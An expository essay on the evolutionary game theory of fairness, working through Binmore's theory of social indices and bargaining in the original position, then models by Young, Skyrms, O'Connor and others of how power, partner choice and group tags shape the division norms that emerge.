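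Binmore calls bargaining in the original position the game of morals. Ślepowroński describes it as a game people can play between rounds of the game of life. Either player may appeal to the original position, and both then bargain over which equilibrium of the game of life to play, as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Nothing binds them to the result, so they will keep to it only if it is an equilibrium. In practice, people rarely have time to bargain this way, and instead coordinate on the deal they would have reached.

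### Empathetic preferences and social indices

To bargain in this way, people must be able to compare being Adam in one situation with being Eve in another. Binmore calls such comparisons empathetic preferences. Ślepowroński gives Binmore's example of someone who would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple. The person knows that Eve is modest, and that Adam likes apples but doesn't mind being naked. An empathetic preference takes account of the other person's tastes, so it avoids the old objection to the Golden Rule that others may not want to be treated as we would like to be. It doesn't require sympathy, which is Binmore's term for concern for the other person's welfare.

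Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a rate of exchange between Adam's units of utility and Eve's can summarise a person's empathetic preferences. Binmore expresses this rate by giving Adam and Eve each a positive number, called a social index. Only the ratio matters, so indices of 6 and 4 mean the same as 3 and 2. The indices can vary with context, so the same two people may have different indices at work and at home.

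Binmore thinks that biology supplies the comparison within the family, through degrees of relationship, but that culture has to supply it between strangers, where people pick up their indices by unconsciously imitating those they admire or respect. He attributes the differences between societies to these cultural indices. All humans share the procedure, as they share the capacity for language, but the indices vary by culture, as languages do.

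### The Meeting Game

Ślepowroński reproduces a game from Binmore's book *Natural Justice* (2005) that shows how the indices affect the outcome. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2, so the disagreement point is d = (4, 2). The table also lists each player's gain over d, and the product and sum of the gains.

| Location | Payoffs (Adam, Eve) | Gains over d | Product of gains | Sum of gains |
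|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 36 | −4, 34 | – | 30 |
| 2 | 6, 36 | 2, 34 | 68 | 36 |
| 3 | 16, 34 | 12, 32 | 384 | 44 |
| 4 | 19, 32 | 15, 30 | 450 | 45 |
| 5 | 22, 30 | 18, 28 | 504 | 46 |
| 6 | 28, 26 | 24, 24 | 576 | **48** (equal gains) |
| 7 | 34, 22 | 30, 20 | **600** | 50 |
| 8 | 40, 18 | 36, 16 | 576 | **52** |
| 9 | 44, 8 | 40, 6 | 240 | 46 |
| 10 | 46, 0 | 42, −2 | – | 40 |

Adam would rather not meet than go to location 1, and Eve would rather not meet than go to location 10. The other eight locations are equilibria, since a player who expects the other to go to one of them does best to go there too. They are also efficient, because moving from one to another always makes one player worse off. The players therefore need some way to choose among them. Location 6 gives them equal gains, location 7 is the Nash bargaining solution, and location 8 gives the largest total payoff.

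Binmore has two rules for fair division, and which one applies depends on whether an outside party can enforce the deal. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) gives both as formulas, in which x is a player's payoff, w is the player's social index, and the subscripts stand for Adam and Eve. Binmore measures gains relative to the status quo, which in this game is the disagreement point.

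Without outside enforcement, the egalitarian rule makes each person's gain proportional to their index:

(x_A − d_A) / w_A = (x_E − d_E) / w_E

With outside enforcement, the utilitarian rule divides each gain by the person's index and chooses the outcome with the largest total:

maximise (x_A − d_A) / w_A + (x_E − d_E) / w_E

With equal indices, the egalitarian rule selects location 6 and the utilitarian rule selects location 8. If Adam's index is 3 and Eve's is 2, the egalitarian choice moves to location 7, where 30/3 and 20/2 are both 10.

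The name "egalitarian" is slightly misleading because the rule gives equal gains only when the indices are equal. A larger index helps a person under the egalitarian rule but hurts them under the utilitarian rule, where it makes their gains count for less. Suppose Adam's index is twice Eve's. No location gives Adam exactly twice Eve's gain, but we can use an equivalent form of the egalitarian rule, which makes the smaller adjusted gain as large as possible. This selects location 8, where the adjusted gains are 18 and 16. The utilitarian rule now selects location 3, which gives Adam 16 instead of the 40 he would get with equal indices. Ślepowroński reverses these effects, with large indices helping under the utilitarian rule. That would be correct if Binmore multiplied the gains by the indices, but he divides by them.

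### Why enforcement changes what is fair

The two rules reflect a disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls, who both began with the original position. Harsanyi argued that if people didn't know who they would be, they would choose the highest average payoff, which leads to utilitarianism. Rawls argued that they would do as much as possible for the worst-off. Binmore thinks that Harsanyi reasoned correctly, and that Rawls avoided the utilitarian conclusion only by rejecting orthodox decision theory. But both assumed that people would honour the deal after learning who they were. Harsanyi appealed to "moral commitment" and Rawls to a "natural duty". Binmore sees no good evidence for either.

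The Meeting Game can illustrate what happens without enforcement. Suppose the indices are equal and a coin toss decides who will be Adam and who will be Eve. Before the toss, both players prefer location 8 to location 6 because its average gain is (36 + 16)/2 = 26, compared with 24. They will choose location 8 if somebody can hold them to the deal. Otherwise, the player who turns out to be Eve has a gain of only 16 and could expect 26 by tossing the coin again.

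Binmore lets either player demand a new round of bargaining in this way, as the economist Robert Sugden notes in a commentary published with Binmore's lecture. Such demands rule out location 8 but not location 6, where the gain is 24 in either role and another toss would change nothing. When the indices are unequal, the same reasoning applies to the gains divided by the indices. Binmore therefore reaches a conclusion close to Rawls's by asking which deals people would stick to, without assuming that they are unusually afraid of ending up at the bottom.

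Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, suggests that this may also help explain why so many societies between the foragers and the modern world were very unequal, since a forager could walk away from a bad deal but a slave couldn't.

Binmore's foragers may, however, have had outside enforcement, since punishment keeps them sharing meat. Both the 2001 and 2006 papers count strong peer pressure as external enforcement, which would lead to utilitarian norms. Binmore recognises this difficulty in the 2001 paper, where he writes that supporting the egalitarian rule requires arguing that two people in a prehistoric band could make only those agreements that they could police themselves, without help from the others. We could avoid the problem by treating the whole band as players, so that no punishment comes from outside, but the two-person argument about tossing the coin again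 would then need to be extended to a group.

The egalitarian rule matches a finding from modern equity theory in social psychology. In experiments, people tend to divide a surplus in proportion to each person's "worth", which can mean effort, merit, need or status, depending on the context. Binmore thinks this finding is right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify how to measure worth in a given situation.

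Binmore also predicts that people in every culture will think it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share of a surplus than someone of low status, though how much smaller will vary. Under the egalitarian rule, high status must therefore go with a small social index. The high-status person may still end up better off overall, since the rule divides only the gains over the status quo. But the prediction fits awkwardly with one of Binmore's own examples, an eighteenth-century dinner at which a poor relative would have been in trouble for taking too large a helping.

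### Why fairness comes to repeat plain bargaining

Adam and Eve could justify any location from 2 to 9 as fair by choosing suitable indices, so it matters a great deal where the indices come from. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* describes this as a general problem. The economist Ehud Kalai had shown that people who divide different surpluses consistently will keep their gains in fixed proportions, but admitted that it was harder to say what the proportions should be. In the paper's own model, individuals can choose their partners, and the alternatives this gives them determine the proportions.

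Binmore argues that the proportions come from bargaining power. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, he claims that, if circumstances stay the same, social evolution will change how people judge each other's worth until the egalitarian solution "coincides with the Nash bargaining solution". He makes the same claim in the 2001 paper. He describes the Nash solution as the agreement that two rational people would reach face to face if each used whatever bargaining power they had. So in the long run, appealing to fairness will lead to the same agreement as simply bargaining.

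In the Meeting Game, that answer is location 7. Suppose Adam and Eve start with equal indices and therefore regard location 6 as fair. If Binmore is right, their indices will drift towards 3 to 2, the ratio of their gains at the Nash solution. Adam's gain rises from 24 to 30 and Eve's falls from 24 to 20. They still follow the same procedure and may sincerely regard the result as fair, but equal gains no longer seem fair to them.

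The utilitarian rule would give no independent guidance at that point either, because with indices of 3 and 2, the adjusted gains add up to 20 at each of the six locations from 3 to 8.

Both papers refer to Binmore's 1998 book *Just Playing* for the full argument. Binmore argues broadly that people copy the habits of those who seem to be doing well. If a way of comparing people helps those who use it to get more, others will tend to adopt it, even if nobody is being cynical, and this can continue until nobody can gain from a further change.

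Fairness may therefore be redundant in an unchanging world, but it can matter when circumstances change, because the indices take time to adjust. Suppose Adam and Eve have settled on indices of 3 and 2 when a new place opens where Adam would get 52 and Eve 20. Their gains there would be 48 and 18, with a product of 864, so plain bargaining would now select the new place. By the old indices, however, the adjusted gains there are 16 for Adam and 9 for Eve, so location 7, with adjusted gains of 10 each, still looks fairer. Until the indices move towards the new ratio of gains, 8 to 3, Eve benefits from a standard of fairness that reflects an earlier balance of power. According to Ślepowroński, Binmore also sees fairness as a way for people to leave an inefficient equilibrium quickly, without waiting for social evolution.

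Binmore accepts that his theory implies fairness norms help people coordinate on one way of balancing power rather than replace it. Power here includes everything in the rules of the game of life that determines which outcomes are possible, not just what each person would get if bargaining failed. Rawls introduced the veil of ignorance to keep such advantages out of people's judgements about justice, but in Binmore's theory they still affect those judgements through the indices.

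### Do people need anything so elaborate?

Sugden accepts much of this picture, including the idea that morality has no source outside biological and social history, but disagrees with Binmore about the original position. In Sugden's example, two drivers approach a crossroads from opposite directions, and one wants to turn across the other's path. On Binmore's theory, each driver would have to work out what the two of them would have agreed to without knowing which driver they were. In Sugden's experience, drivers let whoever arrived first go first. They follow this rule because they expect others to, and they think it unfair when someone pushes in because they rely on the rule and suffer when others break it. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many situations.

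Sugden suspects that Binmore started with a theory about ideally rational people and then looked for it in evolution. Binmore replies that Nash equilibria matter both for rational players and for evolution, so we can sometimes use reasoning about rational people to predict what evolution will produce. In *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006), Binmore adds that people need not imagine bargaining behind a veil, because evolution will produce the same outcome as if they had.

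This answers the complaint that drivers don't think in such a complicated way, but it also makes the theory harder to distinguish from Sugden's. People behind a veil of ignorance might well have agreed on a first-come rule, since every driver will sometimes arrive first and sometimes second. Binmore offers one test that could tell the two accounts apart. If all fairness norms come from the same procedure, they should all vary in the same way with need, ability, effort and status. We have no reason to expect this if they are separate conventions that spread because they were simple. Under a first-come rule, for instance, it makes no difference who is in more of a hurry.

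In his reply to Sugden, Binmore mentions that Skyrms also sees nothing special about fairness norms. Skyrms's models give some support to that view. In them, equal division spreads among people who only copy success or repeat a fixed demand, without needing to imagine being anyone else. If such simple processes are enough, the original position seems unnecessary.

Binmore agrees that social norms usually develop gradually through cultural evolution, but he still thinks Rawls and Harsanyi identified something real about how fairness works. The strongest reason to agree with him is that Skyrms's basic models cover only people in identical positions. They explain why two strangers would split a cake evenly, but not how much more someone should get for working harder or being hungrier. Binmore's theory covers these cases, but its answers depend on the indices. If we infer the indices from the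 divisions people already consider fair, the theory will fit almost any division. It becomes informative when we can predict the indices independently, either from the Nash solution or from how they should change with need or effort.

### Could foragers have policed one another?

The folk theorem requires people to notice and punish cheating. Seabright argues that this creates a dilemma for Binmore, who assumes that people care mainly about themselves and their relatives. If foragers watched each other closely enough to deter selfish cheats, they could also have bargained openly over how to share. A sense of fairness would then have given people no advantage, and those who had one would probably have lost out to harder bargainers. But if foragers often couldn't watch each other, selfish people would have cheated and cooperation would have broken down.

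Seabright thinks the second situation is closer to the truth. A hunting party splits up in the forest, and someone who comes across honey can eat some and hide the rest. Seabright thinks it unlikely that foragers watched each other enough to enforce rules but not enough to bargain over them. A self-interested witness will punish a cheat only if somebody is watching the witness too. Agreeing on rules is easier than enforcing them, because the band only has to meet occasionally.

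Binmore reasonably argues that the capacity for fairness evolved before language was advanced enough for people to negotiate, so our ancestors could have been unable to bargain openly even if they watched each other closely. He accepts that bargaining often replaces fairness in modern commerce, and thinks we now use fairness norms mostly when negotiation is impossible or not worth the trouble.

The reply about monitoring is less complete. Binmore says keeping an eye on the neighbours takes almost no effort in a small community, and recalls living in a village where people enjoyed doing it. Those who fail to punish also risk disapproval, since an insider who treats an outsider as an insider may lose standing. This seems right about behaviour in a camp or village, but it doesn't address the case of the honey that nobody else saw.

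Seabright's own solution is that people evolved a tendency to return kindness and to take revenge on cheats, even when it doesn't serve their interests. This tendency could have benefited them if others could recognise it, because people would rather rely on someone who will return a favour regardless. Even selfish people then have a reason to cooperate, both to earn favours and to seem trustworthy. Seabright also thinks that a sense of justice could have grown out of this tendency. Someone who was fed when hungry can best return the favour when the giver is hungry, which requires imagining the giver's situation. On this view, ideas of justice help people to enforce cooperation as well as to choose between equilibria.

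Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, also objects to the folk theorem, on the grounds that the equilibria of games with several players "lack dynamic stability". This means roughly that people may not reach these equilibria, or stay at them, as they adjust their behavior. According to Seabright, Gintis shows that cooperation can break down dramatically when people are only slightly unreliable at detecting and punishing cheats. Gintis denies that moral rules are solutions to a Nash bargaining problem, and argues that humans evolved to care about reciprocity and their own group.

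Binmore answers that Gintis's standard of stability is too strict. In an indefinitely repeated game, no single strategy without randomisation can meet it, so by that standard evolution would have no stable outcome to reach. Binmore and the economist Larry Samuelson expect populations to drift for long periods among equilibria that give the same payoffs. This reply supports using repeated games in general, but it doesn't show that a band of selfish people with imperfect information would have kept cooperating.

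The two sides agree more about human motives than their arguments suggest. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, and that a few will make large ones. In one of Binmore's models, eight employers and nine workers meet anonymously in each of a fixed number of rounds. Employers can offer high or low wages, and workers on high wages can work hard or shirk. If everyone were selfish, employers would offer only low wages. But if each person has a one in eight chance of automatically reciprocating until anybody breaks the pattern, there is an equilibrium in which employers offer high wages and workers work hard until the final round. Seabright similarly argues that a little genuine reciprocity can support a lot of cooperation.

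They still disagree about where the reciprocity comes from. Gintis and Seabright think that evolution built it into people's preferences, while Binmore thinks that reciprocators have absorbed the norms of everyday life more thoroughly than others. The philosopher Don Ross defends Binmore against both critics in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design* (2006). Seabright understands Ross to hold that departures from self-interest are too small and unreliable to support a theory of justice, and replies that even small ones can change which equilibria are possible. Binmore says that if the critics are right, large parts of *Natural Justice* would need rewriting, but not its main message. That seems reasonable for equilibrium selection, since people who like to reciprocate still have to settle on how much each of them gets.

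## How does unequal power shape the norms that evolve?

Binmore expects bargaining power to change fairness norms slowly, through the social indices people use to compare one another. In other models, which don't use these indices, power affects what people learn to demand, and so which shares a society comes to treat as normal. Power here means an agent's ability to do well, or to make the other party do badly, if bargaining fails.

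### Fallbacks and threats

When two people divide 10 units and value each unit equally, player 1's share under the Nash bargaining solution is

x₁ = d₁ + (10 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters, so a good fallback and a threat can lead to the same division.

| Situation if bargaining fails | d | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Both players have 4 to fall back on | (4, 4) | 5–5 |
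| Player 1 has 4 and player 2 has nothing | (4, 0) | 7–3 |
| Both have 4, but player 1 will destroy player 2's | (4, 0) | 7–3 |
| Neither has anything, but player 1 will do player 2 harm worth 4 | (0, −4) | 7–3 |
| The same, but doing the harm costs player 1 one unit | (−1, −4) | 6.5–3.5 |

A threat helps only if carrying it out would hurt the other player more than the player who made it. The threat must also be believable, and player 2 may doubt that player 1 would give up a unit out of spite.

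LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, connect the two cases to an older distinction in social theory between power over others and power to act. Threats are a form of power over others, which the sociologist Max Weber defined as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance. A good fallback is closer to a power to act, since people who have one can take chances that would be dangerous for others. Both enter the formula through d, but a good fallback makes its owner bolder, while a threat makes the other side more cautious.

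### Why Young's bargainers reach the Nash solution

Nash derived the formula for two rational people. In 1993 Peyton Young showed that people who only react to recent experience can arrive at the same division. His model has two populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each round one landlord and one tenant play the demand game. Each has heard about a random sample of the other side's recent demands and makes whatever demand would have done best against that sample. Occasionally someone demands something else by mistake.

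Suppose landlords have settled on demanding x and tenants on demanding the rest. Then a few tenants ask for slightly more, by an amount δ. A landlord who finds these larger demands in a fraction p of the sample can keep demanding x, and will then get only the fallback d in a fraction p of bargains. Or the landlord can give way and take x − δ every time. Giving way is better when

p > δ / (x − d)

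The denominator is the landlord's gain over the disagreement point. The more people stand to gain from a deal, therefore, the fewer tough demands they need to see before they give way. The table applies this to landlords who have 4 units to fall back on and tenants who have none, with demands that move in steps of 0.1.

| Division (landlord–tenant) | Tough demands that make landlords give way | Tough demands that make tenants give way |
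|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 10% of the sample | 2% |
| 6–4 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 7–3 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 8–2 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 9–1 | 2% | 10% |

At 5–5, a few mistakes by landlords are enough to make tenants accept less, and at 9–1, a few mistakes by tenants are enough to make landlords accept less. The 7–3 split, which is also the Nash solution, is the hardest to upset because neither side is easily led to accept less. (Other kinds of mistakes, such as asking for far too little, can also upset a convention, but when the steps are small, it takes many more of them.) As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the division that is hardest to upset.

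Having more information helps a group for the same reason. A group gives way when enough mistakes turn up in its sample of past bargains, and 2% of a large sample is more mistakes than 2% of a small one. Suppose neither side has a fallback, but landlords hear about 200 past bargains and tenants about only 100. At 5–5, landlords give way after about four tough demands and tenants after about two, so the split shifts in the landlords' favor. The two numbers are equal, at three each, when landlords get 6⅔ units and tenants 3⅓. As O'Connor puts it, a group with more memories switches strategies less often. O'Connor also reports a similar result by Edoardo Gallo for groups with better networks, and suggests that old boys' clubs may give their members such an advantage.

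### Bargaining strength as an exponent

Unequal samples lead to a weighted version of the Nash solution, which maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^α × (x₂ − d₂)^β

The exponents α and β represent bargaining strength, which is a different sense of power from the one used so far. The disagreement point determines what each player gets before they divide the surplus, and the exponents determine how they divide it. If α is twice β, player 1 gets two thirds of the surplus. With d = (4, 0), the surplus is 6 units, so the final division is 8–2. If player 2 has twice the bargaining strength instead, the division is 6–4, and player 1 still gets more because of the fallback.

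In Young's model, each side's exponent is proportional to the amount of information it has, but exponents can have other sources. *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences* (Robles 2003) adds impatience to a version of the model, and each agent's exponent is then its discount factor, a number that is higher for more patient people. Cleverness seems to matter less. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull 1999) studies agents who anticipate the other side's next move and respond to it. This sometimes helps them, but Young's result still holds when both sides have equal information.

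*Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining* covers a case in which people must invest before there is anything to divide. An agent who has to invest more also ends up with a smaller share of the total. This happens because bargaining power in this model comes from being willing to risk a failed relationship for the chance of a larger share, and someone who has to invest heavily in each relationship is less willing to take that risk.

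It is less clear how closely we should expect real norms to follow the Nash formula, because the result depends on what kinds of mistakes people make. Young's bargainers are as likely to make a mistake that loses them a lot as one that loses them little. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, assume instead that people depart from a convention less often when they would lose more by it, and that they tend to depart in directions that would favour them. In the long run their populations reach the egalitarian solution, where both sides gain equally over the disagreement point.

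When the two sides divide a sum of money that they value in the same way, the equal-gains and Nash solutions give the same result. Equal gains over (4, 0) are 3 each, which again gives 7–3. The solutions differ when one side loses more than the other gains in a move between outcomes, as in Binmore's Meeting Game, where equal gains select location 6 and the Nash solution selects location 7. Under both solutions a better fallback brings a larger share, so that conclusion is more robust than the exact formula. It still applies to the very long run, and the wait for enough mistakes can be as long here as in Young's model of a single population.

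### Learning to give way slowly

A better fallback can also help a group while the norm is still forming. Bruner and O'Connor (2016) studied this in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, with academic collaboration in mind. A professor and a student who write a paper together have to divide the work and the credit. The professor may have a higher baseline of success, less to lose if the project fails, or more to gain from working alone. In the models, the less powerful partner can end up at a disadvantage in each of these situations.

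In the version O'Connor describes, two groups learn what to demand of each other, and the more powerful group has a higher disagreement point, meaning that its members get more if bargaining fails. They have less reason to adopt low demands, because failure is not much worse for them than a small share. They therefore move towards low demands more slowly, and meanwhile the other group learns to accommodate them.

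In the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, someone with no fallback gains 3 units per bargain by demanding 3 instead of 7 if everyone in the other group demands 7. Someone with a fallback of 2 gains only 1, so low demands spread more slowly among such people. If the other group is split between demanding 7 and demanding 3, someone with no fallback does better by demanding 3 than 7 once more than 57% of that group demand 7. With a fallback of 2, the threshold rises to 80%. All three conventions are still equilibria, but more starting points now lead to the one that favours the powerful group.

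The greater the difference in power, the more often the powerful group gets the larger share, though not always. If its members happen to meet tough opponents early on, they may learn to accept 3 before the others have learned to offer more. In Nash's theory a better fallback always helps, whereas here it only makes a larger share more likely.

### A few powerful members

Economists including Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney, gave wives a lower disagreement point than husbands and used the Nash solution to predict that wives would do more housework. LaCroix and O'Connor write that divorce might leave wives worse off because women tend to earn less, often have to share their income with the children, and have poorer prospects of remarrying. On this theory, a wife whose position is as strong as her husband's should do half the housework, but women who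 earn as much as their husbands, or more, still tend to do more of it.

LaCroix and O'Connor explain this by distinguishing a person's power from their group's power. In their simulations, 10 to 100 people are split evenly into two groups, A and B, and bargain with members of the other group. Each person remembers the last 5 to 20 demands they faced and always makes the demand that would have done best against those. Everyone has a disagreement payoff of 0 except a few members of B, who have a higher one.

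An example with demands of 4, 5 and 6 shows how a fallback changes what people learn. Player 1 remembers player 2 demanding 5 once and 6 three times, while player 2 remembers player 1 demanding 4 four times. If player 1 has no fallback, demanding 4 would have earned 16 units in total, demanding 5 would have earned 5, and demanding 6 nothing. So player 1 demands 4, player 2 demands 6, and they keep making those demands permanently. With a fallback of 4, the totals for player 1 are 16, 17 and 16, so player 1 tries 5. After player 2 demands 6 again, all three totals are 16, and player 1 chooses at random. If player 1 chooses 6 twice in a row, player 2 starts demanding less, and they end up with player 1 getting 6 and player 2 getting 4, which was impossible without the fallback.

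In the full simulations, LaCroix and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Even one powerful person in a population of ten made it more likely that all of group B would demand 6 from group A, and less likely that B would end up demanding 4. The effect grew with the fallback and was strongest at 4 or 4.5, since powerful people then have nothing to gain by demanding 4, but it also appeared at much lower fallbacks. One powerful person matters less in a larger population, but four in a population of 40 had a stronger effect than one in a population of ten.

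This happens because members of A learn to ask for less when dealing with powerful Bs, and then treat all Bs the same way. Similarly, a woman with a good income may do most of the housework because she and her husband both formed their expectations from couples whose positions were less equal. LaCroix and O'Connor found the same kind of mismatch when they gave everybody a different fallback, averaging 3 in one group and 2 in the other. The group with the higher average had the advantage, and some people got a smaller share than their less powerful partners.

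LaCroix and O'Connor tested whether the effect would vanish once people could judge each other as individuals. They gave each person a separate memory of every partner, and let them rely on general experience only until they knew the partner well. The ordinary members of B still benefited, and in larger populations they did almost as well as the powerful ones.

The effect did disappear when people were paired permanently from the start, so that nobody learned from the rest of the other group. Only the powerful Bs then had an advantage. When people in a population of 40 mixed at random for 100 rounds before pairing off, and the powerful had a fallback of 4.5, 90% of the powerful Bs ended up making the high demand. So did 31% of the ordinary Bs, about twice as many as when nobody was powerful. The ordinary Bs benefited much less than the powerful ones, but they got this benefit after an average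 of only about five bargains each.

A group can gain an advantage when its powerful members are more visible, even if they are no more numerous. In another version, both groups had four powerful members, but the other side encountered those in B more often. Group B gained the advantage, although it was no more powerful than A. LaCroix and O'Connor compare this with American media that depict white people as wealthy and Black people as poor.

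These simulations show how group-level conventions could override individual power. LaCroix and O'Connor say that real societies are unlikely to have followed exactly this process, and the housework pattern has other possible explanations. But the models show that we can't assume two people in equal positions will divide things equally, or that an unequal division means one of them has the weaker position.

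### When gains become fallbacks

A group that gets more today may be able to save more, and so have a better fallback tomorrow. O'Connor built this into a model in her 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness*. One group always ended up with a lasting advantage, even when neither started with one. An initial difference in power was very likely to become permanent. LaCroix and O'Connor suggest a similar cycle in which the power of a few members brings economic gains to their whole group, and these gains then give the whole group power.

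Such a cycle depends on how each group's share affects its next fallback. Suppose two groups always reach the Nash solution, and each group's fallback is half of its last share. If they start at 7–3, their next fallbacks are 3.5 and 1.5, which lead to a 6–4 split. The next split is 5.5–4.5, and the difference gradually disappears. Suppose instead that each group adds a tenth of its share to its existing fallback. With fallbacks of 2 and 0, the groups divide the units 6–4, and their fallbacks become 2.6 and 0.4. The gap in shares then grows by a tenth every round, from 2 to 2.2 to 2.42, until the fallbacks are so large that the groups no longer gain from a deal.

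A small advantage can therefore grow into a large one when wealth accumulates, but may not when people soon use up their income. Conventions make lasting inequality more likely than this arithmetic suggests, because a group that has learned to demand 3 will not move gradually back to 5 as the difference in fallbacks shrinks.

### Leaving for another partner

In all these models, people have to bargain with whoever they meet. Biologists who study partner choice drop this assumption and get a very different result. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André simulated a population of strong and weak individuals who meet at random. When a strong individual meets a weak one, the strong one proposes a division, and the weak one can only accept or refuse. In a single meeting, this gives the strong individual a large advantage, because the weak one does better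 to accept almost any offer than to get nothing. But an individual who refuses can look for another partner. Individuals' offers and the smallest offers they will accept both evolve, and both can depend on the partner's strength.

The results depended on how quickly individuals could find a new partner compared with how long each partnership lasted. When new partners were easy to find, strong individuals' offers to weak ones evolved from nothing to close to half, as much as they offered each other. When partners were hard to find, the offers stayed very low. Nearly equal division evolved even in populations as small as 50 and when only 5% of individuals were weak.

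A short calculation shows why. Let x be the fraction of the population that is weak, and G the average payoff of a weak individual. Refusing an offer means waiting, which reduces the value of the next deal to δG, where δ is a number below 1. (It is unrelated to the step size in Young's model.) A strong individual need offer no more than δG, since that is what the weak one can expect elsewhere. When two weak individuals meet, each is equally likely to propose, so they average half. Therefore

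G = x × 1/2 + (1 − x) × δG

Solving this for G and multiplying by δ gives the offer that strong individuals make to weak ones.

| Value left after waiting (δ) | Offer if half the population is weak | Offer if 5% is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 42% |

If individuals lose almost nothing by waiting, weak ones can hold out until they meet each other, however rare they are. The best alternative a weak individual has, rather than the average one, therefore limits what the strong can demand.

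This seems to contradict D'Arms and colleagues, who found that choosing partners helped unfair divisions survive. But the low demanders in D'Arms and colleagues' simulations had no reason to search for partners, whereas Debove and colleagues let weaker players become choosy about theirs. Partner choice promotes equality when those who would get the small share can use it.

The results are also consistent with the idea that the disagreement point matters. Strength helps an individual dominate a particular meeting, but it adds little power in the sense used here because it barely changes what either individual can get elsewhere. When partners are easy to find, both sides can expect about half from the next deal, so their disagreement points are nearly equal and the Nash solution is a nearly equal split.

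Debove and colleagues recognise that this would change if the strong could force others to deal with them, or stop the weak from cooperating with each other. They think this would usually take too much effort, because the strong would have to spend most of their time guarding their partners. That is plausible for foragers, but a landowner with armed men, or a state that returns runaway slaves, can guard many people with fairly little effort. Debove and colleagues suggest that a lack of alternatives might help explain slavery and despotism in farming and herding societies, though they call the link speculative.

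They also assume in their model that a strong individual produces no more than a weak one. This assumption matters because a partner who adds more to the joint product is worth more to everybody. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, the same three biologists let contributions differ and found that individuals do best by dividing the benefits in proportion to what each contributed. Debove and colleagues think this may help explain why equal sharing is rare in other species, where a strong partner often brings protection or territory that two weak ones could not obtain by working together. In humans, two physically weak people can often produce as much as a weak person and a strong one.

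### When does power predict the norm?

Whether people can escape an unequal division by leaving depends on who else they can deal with. In Debove and colleagues' simulations, weak individuals can pair up with each other. In LaCroix and O'Connor's, a member of the weaker group who walks away from one member of the stronger group can only go to another, who has learned to expect the same large share. A tenant gains little by changing landlords if all landlords ask for the same rent, and much more by finding land that no landlord owns. Power therefore predicts the norm well when two groups need each other and one of them can manage better without a deal, but poorly when the weaker party can do just as well with others in the same position.

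A norm can also outlast the power that produced it. Suppose one group demands 7 and the other 3, and some members of the disadvantaged group begin to demand 5. If the advantaged group has no fallback, its members do better by settling for 5 once about 29% of the disadvantaged group demands it. With a fallback of 4, the threshold rises to 67%. If the disadvantaged group has no fallback, its members should demand 5 only if they expect more than 60% of their opponents to settle for 5. A fallback of 2 lowers this threshold to 33%.

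These numbers support O'Connor's conclusion that unfair norms are more stable when groups are more unequal in power, and that calls for moral reform should come with redistribution of wealth. A modest redistribution may still change nothing for a long time, since 7–3 remains an equilibrium even when the two sides have equal fallbacks, as long as these are below 3. But once the disadvantaged group has more than 3 to fall back on, its members do better to refuse a share of 3, whatever anyone else does.

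## Can unfair norms evolve between groups of equal power?

Two groups can settle on unequal shares even if neither has a fallback option and neither can threaten the other. They only need a group tag, which is a visible marker of membership that others can use to decide how much to demand. The tag can be an otherwise meaningless trait, such as eye colour.

Among people who look alike, unequal division is wasteful. In Skyrms's mixture of high and low demanders, with possible demands of 3, 5 and 7, everyone averages only 3 units. Suppose instead that half the people are blue and half are green, and that blues take 7 and greens take 3 whenever they meet. Blues and greens then divide all 10 units at every meeting between them, so the average payoff is 5, the same as under equal division.

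Nobody gains by being the only one to break this rule, just as neither player in the two-player game gains by departing alone from the 7–3 split. The game's other two equilibria, 5–5 and 3–7, carry over to the groups in the same way.

Small differences between the groups tend to grow. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, imagines that 60% of blues but 30% of greens make the high demand, while everyone else makes the low one. In the 3-5-7 game, a blue who demands 7 from greens averages 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 units, and a green who demands 7 from blues averages 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. Demanding 3 always brings 3. High demands therefore spread among blues and die out among greens, and each change speeds up the other.

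Bruner simulated two groups of equal size under the replicator dynamics, with possible demands of 4, 5 and 6. In nearly 60% of runs, the groups evolved to divide equally. In the rest, one group came to demand 6 and the other 4, and each group was equally likely to get the larger share.

### Bargaining from memory

The best-known model of this kind is older and does not involve imitation. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates people who meet at random and play the 3-5-7 game. They learn much as people do in LaCroix and O'Connor's later simulations, by making the best reply to the last few demands they faced, but they occasionally choose a demand at random.

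Without tags, a population tends towards one of two states. In one, nearly everyone demands 5. In the other, which Axtell and colleagues call fractious, people demand 7 at some times and 3 at others. Someone who has never met a demand of 5 will never make one, because 5 and 7 both succeed only against opponents who demand 3, and 7 brings more. In one run with 100 people, the fractious state lasted for more than a billion periods, with about one bargain per person in each period. People got about a quarter of the pie on average, half of what they would have got by sharing equally.

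With tags, people keep separate memories of each group, so different norms can develop within groups and between them. Axtell and colleagues describe four runs with 50 dark and 50 light agents, which differed only in their random starting points and the chance events that followed:

- After 150 periods, everyone was dividing roughly equally.
- After 150 periods, the groups were dividing equally with each other, but the lights were in a fractious state among themselves.
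- After 225 periods, both groups were sharing equally among themselves, but darks were taking 7 from lights.
- After 260 periods, darks were sharing equally among themselves and taking 7 from lights, who were in a fractious state.

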